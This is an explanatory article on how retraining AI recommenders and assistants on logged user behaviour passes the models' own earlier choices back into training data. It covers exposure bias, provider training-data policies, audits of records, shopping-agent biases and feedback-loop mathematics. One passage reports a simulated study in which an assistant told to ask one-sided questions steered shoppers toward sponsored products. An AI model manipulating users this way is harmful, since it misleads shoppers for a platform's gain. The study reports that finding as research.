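# Retraining AI models on records of what users wanted: feedback contamination and how to control it

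## What intent records are and how they return to training

An intent record is an entry that an online service stores about what a user wanted. It may hold the user's request, the system's interpretation of the request, or an action that the company treats as evidence of intent, such as a click or a purchase. An assistant such as ChatGPT stores the conversation, while a shop stores the search, the products on the page and the sale. Companies often use these records to train the next version of the model that helped produce them. This provides a steady supply of examples from real use, but the model's earlier choices shape part of the data it later learns from.

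The problem starts when the system systematically misreads what users mean (a "light jacket" can be a thin one or a pale one). If the records store the system's interpretation as the users' actual intent, retraining passes the mistake on to the new model.

### The entries in a record

Suppose a shopper types "cheap printer" and means one that is cheap to run, but the shop's software labels the request as a search for a low purchase price. The shop might then keep the following entries.

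| Entry | In this example | Usual role in training |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | "cheap printer" | Input to the model |
| The system's label | Low purchase price | Target for the part of the model that interprets requests |
| The items shown | Twelve printers, cheapest first | List of candidates, if the shop keeps it |
| Click or purchase | She opens the third and buys it | Positive example |
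| Follow-up message | "Which cartridges does it take?" | Sign of a poor answer, or simply a new request |
| Return or complaint | She sends it back, citing the price of ink | Negative example, if the shop links it to the sale |

The shopper's words come from her alone, and the label comes entirely from the software. Her click depends on both, because she could click only on something the shop had put on the page.

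Assistants keep much the same material. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (version of 29 June 2026) lists prompts, generated content, the model's thinking steps, interaction logs and feedback among the data the company collects from its assistant, Gemini. According to *Copilot's April 24 Data Policy*, a post by Vazquez-Elsayed (2026) on a software vendor's blog, the data from GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, include the suggestions that a programmer accepts or modifies. Some entries are recorded when the user has made no request. Google warns that a noise resembling "Hey Google" can activate Gemini by accident, and that if Gemini responds, it treats the input like a normal activation. Depending on the user's settings, Google then uses the data to improve its services, including the technology for reducing accidental activations.

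Engineers sort the feedback in these records into two kinds. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user knowingly gives, such as a star rating or a thumbs down. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a company treats as a judgement without having asked for one, such as a click, a purchase, a rephrased request, the time someone spends on a page, or even silence. People give implicit feedback while acting for their own purposes, and may not know that the company is recording it. Their behaviour can also have causes other than their own preferences, as when someone buys a gift or settles for the only product in stock.

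### One turn of the cycle

The cycle is easiest to follow in a recommender system, software that chooses which items to show each user, usually by learning from past behaviour. One common method, collaborative filtering, assumes that people who agreed in the past will agree again, so a shop using it suggests to each customer what similar customers bought. Assistants go through the same steps, but they choose among interpretations of a request instead of items.

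First the model serves the request. It scores the possible printers, or the possible meanings of "cheap printer", and the service acts on the highest scores. The exposure is whatever the service shows the user, and so what the user could have chosen. The propensity is the probability that the system shows a given item or acts on a given reading. The system may show the highest-scoring options nearly every time, so some companies add exploration, which means deliberately showing some options that the current model scores lower, to learn about them.

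The service then logs the event. A well-designed log records the exposure, the propensity and the click, not just the query and the sale. It also records each entry's provenance, meaning who or what produced it, under which model version, and what anyone has done to it since.

Next, engineers use a rule to turn the log into training examples. A common rule counts a purchase as a positive example and an item the user saw but ignored as a negative one. In reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce outputs that get more reward, the rule assigns points instead, say one for a sale and minus one for a return. Under either rule, the printer sale counts as a success for the reading "low purchase price", unless the return is logged before the engineers close the data set.

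Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its scores fit these examples, and nobody asks the shopper what they meant. Testing may also miss the error, because a model that repeats the misreading will pass if the test cases come from the same log. A held-out intent set guards against this. It consists of requests whose meaning somebody established independently of the model's reading, and the team uses it only for testing.

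Finally the company deploys the new model, which determines what the next users see. Their clicks fill the next log, which is used to train the next model. This cycle is a feedback loop. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, describe it mathematically as a pair of coupled systems, in which the recommender's output is the user's input and the user's clicks or watch time are the recommender's input. They argue that the standard practice of training on a large static dataset leaves this coupling out. For instance, many recommenders represent each viewer's preferences and each item as fixed lists of numbers, although recommendations can change what viewers like and what creators make. The paper is a position paper and does not include new measurements of the loop's strength.

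Companies also pay people to label some requests. Google has human reviewers assess a subset of Gemini chats and suggest better responses, which it uses to improve its models. But every judgement costs money, while the log is a by-product of running the service, and a large service handles far more requests than it could pay people to read. New products and phrases also appear in the log on the day people start using them, whereas annotators need instructions and time. Annotators also have to guess what a user meant by a request such as "cheap printer".

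There is some evidence that the logs help. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, believes real-world usage data improves the models, and that internal tests with data from Microsoft employees led to higher acceptance rates. But an acceptance is itself implicit feedback. The tests indicate that programmers accepted more suggestions, which is weaker than showing that the suggestions did what the programmers needed.

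### Contamination, noise, changing tastes and poisoning

Feedback contamination is the part of logged training data that reflects the model's earlier choices or readings but that the people training the model treat as independent evidence of what users want. A short formula locates it. If users can click only on what the system shows them, then for any item

P(click) = P(system shows the item) × P(user clicks | system shows the item)

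The first factor is the propensity, which the model sets, and the second gives information about the user's preference. Suppose a shop shows printer A in 90 of every 100 sessions and printer B in the other 10, to similar groups of shoppers. Shoppers click on A 10% of the time they see it and on B 30% of the time. For every 100 sessions, the log will hold nine clicks on A and three on B. An engineer who counts clicks as votes will rank A ahead by three to one, even though shoppers who saw B were three times as likely to click as those who saw A.

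Contamination differs from random noise, such as accidental taps or children playing with phones. Random errors have no consistent direction, so their effect on an average shrinks as records accumulate. Contamination skews the records in a direction set by the model, so after a million sessions under the same policy, the shop would still find A ahead by three to one.

A real change in what people want is harder to separate from contamination. If households stop printing photographs and start looking for plain office machines, clicks will shift, and a model that follows them is working properly. But the recommender may itself have caused the change. Dean and colleagues show how this can happen with a toy model of boredom, in which a viewer has attention span x and the system recommends a video of quality q. At each step the watch time is q·x, and the attention span then becomes 0.5x + q. With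 a steady run of videos of quality 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. A long run of quality 0.5 brings the attention span down to 1, after which a video of quality 1 earns a watch time of only 1. The record is accurate, because the viewer did watch less, but an engineer who concludes that the video is worse has mistaken an effect of earlier recommendations for evidence about the video.

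Data poisoning requires an adversary who plants false records to change the model, such as a seller who pays for clicks on his own printers. Contamination can arise even when every shopper is honest and every component works as designed. Defences against poisoning may therefore miss contamination. A filter for fake accounts or sudden bursts of activity, for example, will not flag ordinary customers who buy what the shop has shown them.

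Researchers mostly use the terms "feedback loop" or "algorithmic confounding" for this subject. In statistics, a confounder is a factor that influences two things and so distorts the apparent relation between them. Here the algorithm influences both what users see and what they then choose.

An older search technique produces a similar effect without any user behaviour. In blind relevance feedback, a search engine treats its own top results, usually 10 to 50 documents, as relevant. It adds characteristic words from them to the query and searches again. This often improves the results. But when a query about copper mines first brings up documents on mines in Chile, the second search can drift towards Chile, although the user never mentioned the country.

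### Assistant providers' rules on training with conversations

*How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as assistants that collect conversations to improve their responses. The default settings differ by provider.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (version of 13 March 2026) states that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. *What if I want to keep my history on* (as of June 2026) describes data sharing as "enabled for you by default" on the personal Free, Plus and Pro plans. Opting out applies only to new conversations. Data sharing is off by default for business products and for the API, which lets other software use the models.

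Google has also trained on chats by default, through a single setting that controlled both training and chat history. In March 2025 Google stated that the setting, then called Gemini Apps Activity, was on by default for adults. Its help pages still gave that default for the renamed Keep Activity setting on 8 November 2026, according to the anoni.net community's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026). Later that month, Google announced in *We’re updating controls in the Gemini app* that users would be able to keep their history while opting out of training, with a global rollout "in the coming weeks".

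Sources disagree on whether Gemini's new training setting is on or off by default. *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) reports that it is off. UA.News' *Google separates Gemini chat history and AI training settings*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says users must find the setting and turn it off themselves. Google's announcement does not settle the point, so anyone who needs to know how Google gathered a Gemini log after the change can check the setting on a new account. UA.News adds that the new settings apply only to future chats, and that Google will not remove chats that have already been reviewed and added to training data.

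Anthropic requires its users to choose whether their chats can train future models. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, dated 28 August 2025, gave existing users of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans until 8 October to decide; after that date, they had to make a selection before they could continue. The company keeps the data for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days otherwise. New users decide when they sign up. The Dutch consumers' association Consumentenbond tells them in *Bescherm je privacy bij AI* (2026) that they can untick the box, which suggests that it is ticked by default. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* confirmed in its summary of changes effective 8 July 2026 that users control this setting.

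GitHub moved to training by default in the same year. Its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), published on 25 March, announced that from 24 April the company would train on inputs, outputs, code snippets and context from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. The change did not apply to Business and Enterprise customers.

These rules affect whose wishes the training data can represent. The data largely excludes business customers, but it can still include people who have opted out if they give explicit feedback. By August 2026, OpenAI was telling these users that a thumbs up or down may send the entire conversation to training. Google likewise collects up to the last 24 hours of chats when users who have Keep Activity off submit feedback. Such users contribute the conversations that prompted them to comment, and there is little reason to expect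 those to resemble the rest.

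## Checking what a record says about what the user meant

Clicks and purchases can have causes other than the user's own preferences, so an engineer who labels a sale as a positive example is assuming one of several possible explanations. It is better to check the others before training, while the stock level, the delivery address and the rest of the session are still available.

### An audit for each type of record

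The audit takes the same four steps for every type of record:

1. Write the label out as a sentence about the user, such as "this shopper wants a printer with a low purchase price".
2. List everything else that would have left the same entry in the log.
3. For each alternative, find a field that would look different if that alternative were true.
4. Keep the label, weaken it to something the record supports, or leave the record out of training.

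A weaker label, which records what the user did but not why, can still be useful. For example, "bought the printer listed third of twelve" is true whatever the shopper's reasons were, and a model that is also given the printer's position can learn from it.

| Record | What else could have produced it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | A gift, or another person using the account | Delivery name, gift wrapping, device |
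| Purchase of a similar item | The shop had run out of the one the customer wanted | Original search, stock level at the time |
| Click | The item stood near the top of the page | Clicks on the same item in other positions |
| Option left as it was | The user never noticed the choice | Behaviour of users who saw a different default |
| Long session or repeated snack purchase | Impulse | Later ratings, cancellations, answers to a survey |
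| Return | Damage, wrong size, late delivery | The customer's reason, time since the sale |
| No complaint | The user gave up or went elsewhere | A rephrased request soon afterwards |

Gift purchases reflect real preferences, but they are recorded under the wrong person. If a man buys his niece a drum kit, the shop can count the sale towards demand for drums and leave it out of his profile. Gift wrapping suggests that a purchase is a gift, but its absence proves little, since people also wrap presents at home. Shared accounts are harder to untangle because one history mixes several people's tastes, and the average may suit none of them.

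Substitute purchases can teach a model a false synonym. Suppose a customer searches for oat milk, finds none in stock and buys soya milk instead. After training on many such pairs, a model may return soya milk when someone searches for oat milk. The record shows only that the customer accepted soya when there was no oat milk, and an engineer can tell this only if the log includes the stock level.

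People click more on search results near the top even when a lower one answers their query better, partly because they stop looking early. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) reports that researchers measured this bias with eye-tracking, and that ranking algorithms improved once engineers allowed for it. The effect of a default can also be measured, by comparing similar customers who were shown different defaults. If 90% keep a delivery option when the box starts out ticked, but only 15% tick it themselves, then the default determined the outcome for about 75 customers in every 100.

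A return can contradict the label for what a user wanted, depending on the reason. Returning a printer because of the price of ink contradicts the label "low purchase price", but returning it because of a broken lid is irrelevant to that label. Keeping a product doesn't prove that the user was satisfied, because a cheap item may not be worth the trip to the post office. A shop can at least wait until the return period ends before it counts a sale as a success.

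Silence is the easiest record to collect, but it is among the weakest evidence of what a user meant. Suppose that of 100 people who ask a shop's AI assistant for a cheap printer, 60 get what they meant, 25 give up silently and 15 object. A rule that treats silence as success scores the assistant at 85% and adds 25 misreadings to the training data as correct examples. Some of the 25 will have rephrased the request before giving up, and the shop can find them in the log. To find the others, it has to ask a random sample of the people who said nothing whether they got what they meant.

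### Choices that people would rather not have made

Impulse is the hardest item in the table because the person chose the product for themselves, with the alternatives in view, and may still not have wanted it.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to the host of a party. A guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips, so the host refills it, but the guest may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. The host assumes that people's choices show what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue that most models of online users rest on the same assumption, and that it can lead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare to make them worse off.

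Their argument takes the form of a mathematical model. It divides the user into an impulsive part (system 1) and a forward-looking part (system 2), and treats the preferences of system 2 as the user's own. The user goes through a stream of posts or videos one at a time. After each item, with probability p, system 1 moves straight on to the next. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 still wants more with probability q after each item, and an item it wants is worth v on average. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. This gives, for anyone who finds the platform worth visiting,

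expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wants, and the second covers the items system 1 adds after the point where the user would rather have stopped. Setting v = 3 and W = 1 gives these results.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
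| Holds the user's real interest for longer | 0 | 8/9 | 9 | 18 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |

Both of the middle rows would appear in the log as sessions of nine items. A team that tracks session length would count both changes as improvements, although one nearly doubles the benefit to the user and the other cuts it by 40%. When p exceeds 10/11, the benefit turns negative and the user stops visiting, so the team would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

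*The Inversion Problem* extends this argument to almost any algorithm that learns from human behaviour. Kleinberg and Mullainathan distinguish predicting what people will do from inferring the mental state behind it, such as a preference or a piece of knowledge. They call the second task inversion, by analogy with sonar. A submarine's crew can work out distance from the delay of an echo only because they know how sound travels through water. Similarly, an engineer needs some account of how preferences lead to clicks before inferring a preference from a click, and more clicks alone will not provide it. For example, a "smart pantry" that watches its owner eat could get better at predicting snacking, and order larger and larger bags of Doritos, without inferring whether the owner wants to snack that much.

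The argument also applies to experts, including annotators paid to label requests. An algorithm trained on radiologists' reports learns what they said about each X-ray, including what they said when tired. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. As far as they know, systems that automate such judgements typically do not collect data on hours worked.

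Both papers favor what people want on reflection over what they choose quickly, which is as much a philosophical choice as a psychological one. Someone who watches football every night but tells a survey that they would prefer documentaries may be describing the person they would like to be. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and concede that nobody can hope to measure "true" preferences. But their argument requires only that quick choices and considered answers differ systematically, because a team then has to decide which of them its labels represent.

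### When behaviour is still good evidence

The party host can safely refill the salad bowl. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a version of this for their model. Suppose system 1 takes over with probability at most α for any content on offer, and the average value of an item always lies within β of some figure v₀. If the platform then picks whatever produces the longest sessions, the user loses at most

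2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

compared with the content that would have been best for them, where T is the expected session length with that best content. For α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 5, the loss is at most about 1.2, out of a benefit of roughly 10. So engagement is a reasonable guide when nothing on offer is very hard to put down and everything is about equally worthwhile. A household's regular order of toilet paper probably comes closer to this than an evening of short videos.

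The requirement of equal value matters even when users don't act on impulse, because sessions can also grow when a service makes people work harder. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A team cannot see α or β in its log, but it can ask a sample of users how satisfied they were and check whether the changes that lengthened sessions also raised satisfaction.

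Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made such a comparison on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read the tweets from both lists in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The chronological list already reflects people's own decisions about whom to follow, so a difference between the lists suggests an effect of the ranking.

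The ranking favoured emotional tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, and participants did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Yet earlier randomised experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. More time spent therefore did not mean that people preferred the tweets selected for them, at least for political content. The result does not show that people disliked the ranked feed as a whole. Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the tweets participants said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have contained more tweets that matched the reader's existing views.

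*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of engagement on the same platform, by then called X. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 US users and asked about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts, then calculated how closely the ranking of those values matched users' own ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their stated values moderately well (0.30), but the feed tended to amplify values that users ranked lower (−0.15). In a replication, the mismatch held for Democrats (−0.20) but not for Republicans (0.04), so the overall figure is less certain than the difference between the parties.

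The participants' own actions varied in how well they matched.

| Action | Match with stated values, Democrats | Match with stated values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to argue, and that the feed then shows them more of what they argued with. They did not test this causally, and replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, so the reply figures come from few events. The pattern still matters when choosing labels, because code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

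How quickly users choose may explain part of the gap between their engagement and their stated wishes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe *Automating Automaticity* (2022), an audit of Facebook by Agan, Mullainathan and others. It compared the algorithm that ranks friends' posts, which learns from fast and largely automatic reactions, with the one that suggests new friends, where users choose more deliberately. In the United States, the post-ranking algorithm ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users, and posts by white friends lower for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for each user's interest in the content, and users who answered a survey valued the posts of both groups about equally. The friend suggestions did not have the same bias.

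The two algorithms differ in more than the speed of the choices they learn from, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause. In a more direct laboratory test, participants used a simplified recommender, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Kleinberg and Mullainathan report the direction of these effects but not their size.

They propose that engineers compare quick actions with slower ones and look most closely at content where the two differ. They suggest that clicking may be more automatic than finishing an article or commenting on it. The results from X complicate this advice, because replies matched people's values less well than likes did, even though a reply usually takes more effort. Someone who puts effort into responding to a post cares about it but may not want more like it. A team would do better to test each action against a sample of users' stated wishes than to rank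 actions by how deliberate they seem.

Stated wishes can mislead too. Milli and colleagues note that economists have traditionally trusted choices more, because what people say may not predict what they do and survey answers can reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear. Even an honest answer can mislead if the question leaves something out. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, constructs a case with two pairs of headphones. Pair B is far more comfortable, pair A is far better on another feature, and their battery life is equal. An assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. One simulated shopper cares most about comfort and another cares most about the feature the assistant left out. Both truthfully answer "comfort", so a program that goes by this answer picks B for both. B is the better choice for the first shopper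 (0.80 against 0.53 for A on Li's scale of benefit) but the worse one for the second (0.52 against 0.76).

Li then ran 40 simulated cases in which one of the two products had a sponsor. Instructing the assistant to ask such one-sided questions raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%, while only telling it that the platform would benefit did not change the share. The preferences were invented, so we can't use these percentages to predict what real shoppers would choose. Still, the example shows why a log should store the assistant's question with the user's answer.

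### Purchases made by shopping agents

Some customers now use a shopping agent, a program that uses a language model to browse a shop and to choose and buy products for them. The shop records the sale under the customer's name, but the choice may reflect the agent's tendencies more than the customer's taste.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured these habits with ACES, a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They told agents to choose a good product for a typical person. They ran 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories, shuffling the positions and randomly varying the prices, ratings and tags so they could separate the effect of each from the appeal of the product itself.

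| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured position | Top row, middle columns | Top row, first column | Top row, third and fourth columns |
| Price rise that a move to the top row offsets | About 100% | About 100% | About 17% |
| Chance of selection with an "Overall Pick" tag, up from 10% | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chance of selection with a "Sponsored" tag, down from 10% | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

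If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and one in the middle of the top row about five times as often. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The biases also persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain list of product data, so they do not come from how the models process images.

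A new version of a model can behave differently from the previous one. When the researchers switched from a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash to the official release, the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top, and sales shifted substantially between products. The exact figures in the table may therefore not hold for newer agents.

The agents did follow explicit instructions well, and the most recent models in the study made almost no errors when the customer specified a budget, a colour or a brand. An instruction to prioritise price also made them more sensitive to price, although some bias towards certain positions remained. This suggests separating the customer's instructions in the record, which are evidence of what the customer wants, from the choice among the products that satisfy them, which largely reflects the agent.

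How far can an agent guess the rest from a description of the person? In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to each complete two hypothetical shopping tasks, such as finding a monitor for home use or an outfit for a summer wedding, with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The researchers then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a profile of each participant's background, personality and shopping habits, and had it repeat the tasks as that person's "digital twin".

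The person and their twin chose the same product in 1.3% of cases, or one session in 80. The agents added a product to the cart in 76 of 80 sessions by one count in the paper, and in every session according to another passage. All the human participants also bought something, as their instructions encouraged them to, so full carts do not distinguish agents from people. An agent can therefore finish a purchase almost every time while hardly ever picking the product its human counterpart picked.

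The 1.3% figure probably overstates how badly an agent would serve its owner. Amazon sells many monitors, and someone might be equally happy with several of them. The study did not ask people to repeat their tasks, so it doesn't show how often they would make the same choice again. The twins also worked from a profile, whereas a real customer could tell the agent what to look for. But the specific product matters for a training label, and in this study the agent's choice was almost useless for predicting the person's.

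If a shop logged such purchases as the customer's taste, it would mistake the effects of its own page layout and tags for demand. Agents would buy a product partly because the shop had placed it in the top row and marked it "Overall Pick", and a model that learned from those sales would rank it higher still. Customers who used the same agent would also start to look alike in the shop's records. In the Rufus study, 45% of the agents' selections were duplicates, compared with 23% of the people's. A recommender that matches similar customers could then suggest one person's purchases to another because they use the same agent.

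A change of agent could look like a change in customers' taste in the sales records. When choosing from the same eight watches in the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time and GPT-4.1 chose it about 25% of the time. If every customer of such a shop switched from GPT-4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4, the watch's share of sales would rise by about 20 percentage points without anyone wanting it more.

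Neither study measured these effects in a real purchase log, since one used a mock shop and the other used hypothetical tasks. A retailer could do so if it could tell agents' purchases from people's, for example through separate agent accounts or signed purchase mandates, in which customers authorise an agent to buy for them. It could then compare return and repurchase rates for the two groups, and retrain its recommender with and without the agents' purchases to see how much the rankings change.

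## Working out how a misreading grows over repeated retraining

If a misreading gets past these checks and into the training data, how far it spreads depends on what the shop shows its customers and on the rule for training the next model on their purchases. A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic.

### An invented example: the light jacket

A shop's assistant handles requests for a "light jacket". Of the users who ask for one, 60% mean a jacket of low weight and 40% mean one in a pale colour. No jacket in the shop is both. The assistant picks one reading per request and shows only jackets of that kind. Users buy with probability 0.5 if they see the kind they meant and 0.15 if they see the other. For every 1,000 requests, this gives the following sales.

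| The assistant shows | Buyers who meant low weight | Buyers who meant pale | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight jackets | 600 × 0.5 = 300 | 400 × 0.15 = 60 | 360 |
| Pale jackets | 600 × 0.15 = 90 | 400 × 0.5 = 200 | 290 |

In case 1, the assistant starts out reading every request as "pale". Per 1,000 requests, it logs 290 pale purchases and no lightweight ones, although 90 of the buyers wanted something else. The engineers train the next model to pick the reading with the most purchases, so it also reads every request as "pale", and so does every model after it. More data of the same kind would not help. The shop loses 70 sales per 1,000 requests and has no record of them.

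A little exploration may not be enough to break the pattern. If the assistant shows lightweight jackets for 100 requests in 1,000, the log holds 100 × 0.36 = 36 lightweight purchases and 900 × 0.29 = 261 pale ones, and the rule still picks "pale". Lightweight jackets would need about 45% of the displays before their purchases outnumbered the others. (Dividing purchases by displays would expose the error at once, a correction that a later section works through.)

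Case 2 uses a gentler rule. The assistant starts by choosing each reading half the time, and after every round the engineers set each reading's share of displays to its share of the logged purchases. The first 1,000 requests produce 500 × 0.36 = 180 lightweight purchases and 500 × 0.29 = 145 pale ones, so the share of "low weight" becomes 180/325, or 55.4%. In general, if the share is s, the next share is

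0.36s / (0.36s + 0.29(1 − s))

The odds are easier to follow. The odds of "low weight" are its share divided by the share of "pale", and each round changes them by a fixed factor:

next odds = current odds × 0.36/0.29 ≈ current odds × 1.24

The odds start at 1, so after n rounds they are 1.24ⁿ, and the share is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

| Rounds of retraining | Odds of "low weight" | Share of "low weight" | Sales per 1,000 requests | Chance that a user who meant pale buys |
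|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 325 | 32.5% |
| 2 | 1.54 | 61% | 332 | 28.8% |
| 5 | 2.95 | 75% | 342 | 23.9% |
| 10 | 8.69 | 90% | 353 | 18.6% |
| 20 | 75.5 | 99% | 359 | 15.5% |

After two rounds the model almost matches the true split of 60 to 40, but only by accident, and the next round overshoots it. By round 20 the assistant hardly ever shows a pale jacket, although 40% of users still want one. A team that watched total sales would see them improve for 20 rounds, while the people who meant "pale" became half as likely to buy.

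The reading that produces more purchases per display takes over, even if fewer people mean it. If users who meant "pale" were keener and bought with probability 0.7, pale jackets would sell 90 + 280 = 370 per 1,000 displays, against 360 for the majority reading, and the minority reading would slowly replace the majority one.

How fast the misreading grows depends on how much old data the engineers keep. The table assumes that they train each model on the latest round only. If they train on everything since the start, in rounds of equal size, the share of "low weight" still rises, but only to 62% after 5 rounds, 65% after 10 and 68% after 20. Statisticians study such accumulating logs with urn models, in which someone draws a ball and then adds another of the same colour. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) uses urns to analyse software that allocates police patrols, where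 officers record crime in the places the software sends them.

### Five places where a loop can form

Both cases assume that the mix of users and their wishes stay the same. In a real service, the model's decisions can change both. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish five types of loop by the part of the system that a decision affects. They simulated each type on a platform that decides whether to recommend a single item to users from two groups.

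| Type of loop | What the decision changes | In the jacket shop | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the service | People who mean "pale" stop coming | One group shrinks from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 and stays there |
| Individual | What users want | Customers grow fond of the jackets they keep seeing | Interests polarise |
| Feature | What the system observes about users | A customer's click history reflects earlier displays | The initial error disappears |
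| ML model | Which examples reach the training data | The log has sales only for readings the assistant acted on | The error disappears quickly for one group and slowly for the other |
| Outcome | What the user does this time | Someone who meant "low weight" buys a pale jacket anyway | Predictions settle about 0.2 above one group's true interest and 0.2 below the other's |

The jacket example contains an ML model loop and an outcome loop. Several types of feedback loop can operate at once, and they may need different remedies. For instance, logging more displays doesn't help with customers who have already left.

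In the simulated feature loop, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The users' responses depended only on their true interest, so new clicks gradually corrected the estimate. In the outcome loop, by contrast, a recommendation itself made a click 20% more or less likely, and retraining built that effect into the predictions. A loop can therefore correct an error if the new records contain evidence about the misjudged quantity that does not depend on the error.

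The ML model loop also depended on chance. The platform learned about the second group only because noise in the data occasionally pushed one of its members above the recommendation threshold. This never happens in Case 1, so its error is permanent.

In Case 2, retraining can correct a model that starts out favoring the minority's reading. If "low weight", the majority's reading, starts with only 10% of the displays, its odds still grow by a factor of 1.24 per round, and it becomes the more common reading after 11 rounds. Further retraining then removes the minority's reading.

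These simulations show what each type of loop can do under chosen conditions, but give little evidence of how common each result is. Pagan and colleagues also warn against equating a reinforcing loop with an unstable one. In Case 2, for example, every round reinforces the stronger reading, yet the system settles because a share can't exceed 100%.

### When retraining settles down

The most general results on this question come from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate and so make default more likely. Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the data that arise after a company deploys that model, and loss the average prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of model.

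- A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ*), the data that θ* itself gives rise to. Retraining it returns the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss of all models when each is scored on the data from its own deployment.

A version of their coin-tossing example shows the difference. Suppose 70% of a group of customers would buy a product unprompted, and the shop promotes it more heavily when its model predicts a higher chance that they will buy. If the model predicts a purchase with probability 0.5 + θ, the promotion makes the actual probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. A model trained on data from before the promotion predicts 70%, but after deployment 74% buy. The next model predicts 74%, and 74.8% buy. The predictions converge on 75%, where they match the share of customers who buy, so retraining no longer changes the model.

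The optimal model in this example predicts that 83% of customers will buy, but only 77% do. Its prediction is further from the actual rate than the stable model's, but its squared error is lower because the heavier promotion makes customers' behaviour more predictable. Neither model recovers the 70% who would have bought unprompted, so a stable model can be perfectly accurate about the behaviour it helps to cause and still be wrong about what people wanted beforehand.

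Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the best fit, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change with the parameters or the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Convergence is therefore guaranteed when this ratio is below 1, which requires the data to respond weakly to the model compared with how sharply the loss rises. If the ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000. When ε is small, the stable and optimal models are also close together.

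The proof needs a smooth loss that curves upwards everywhere (strong convexity), as well as the limit on ε. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Traffic can behave similarly. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road becomes congested. If the system then redirects everyone to the alternative, that road will jam too.

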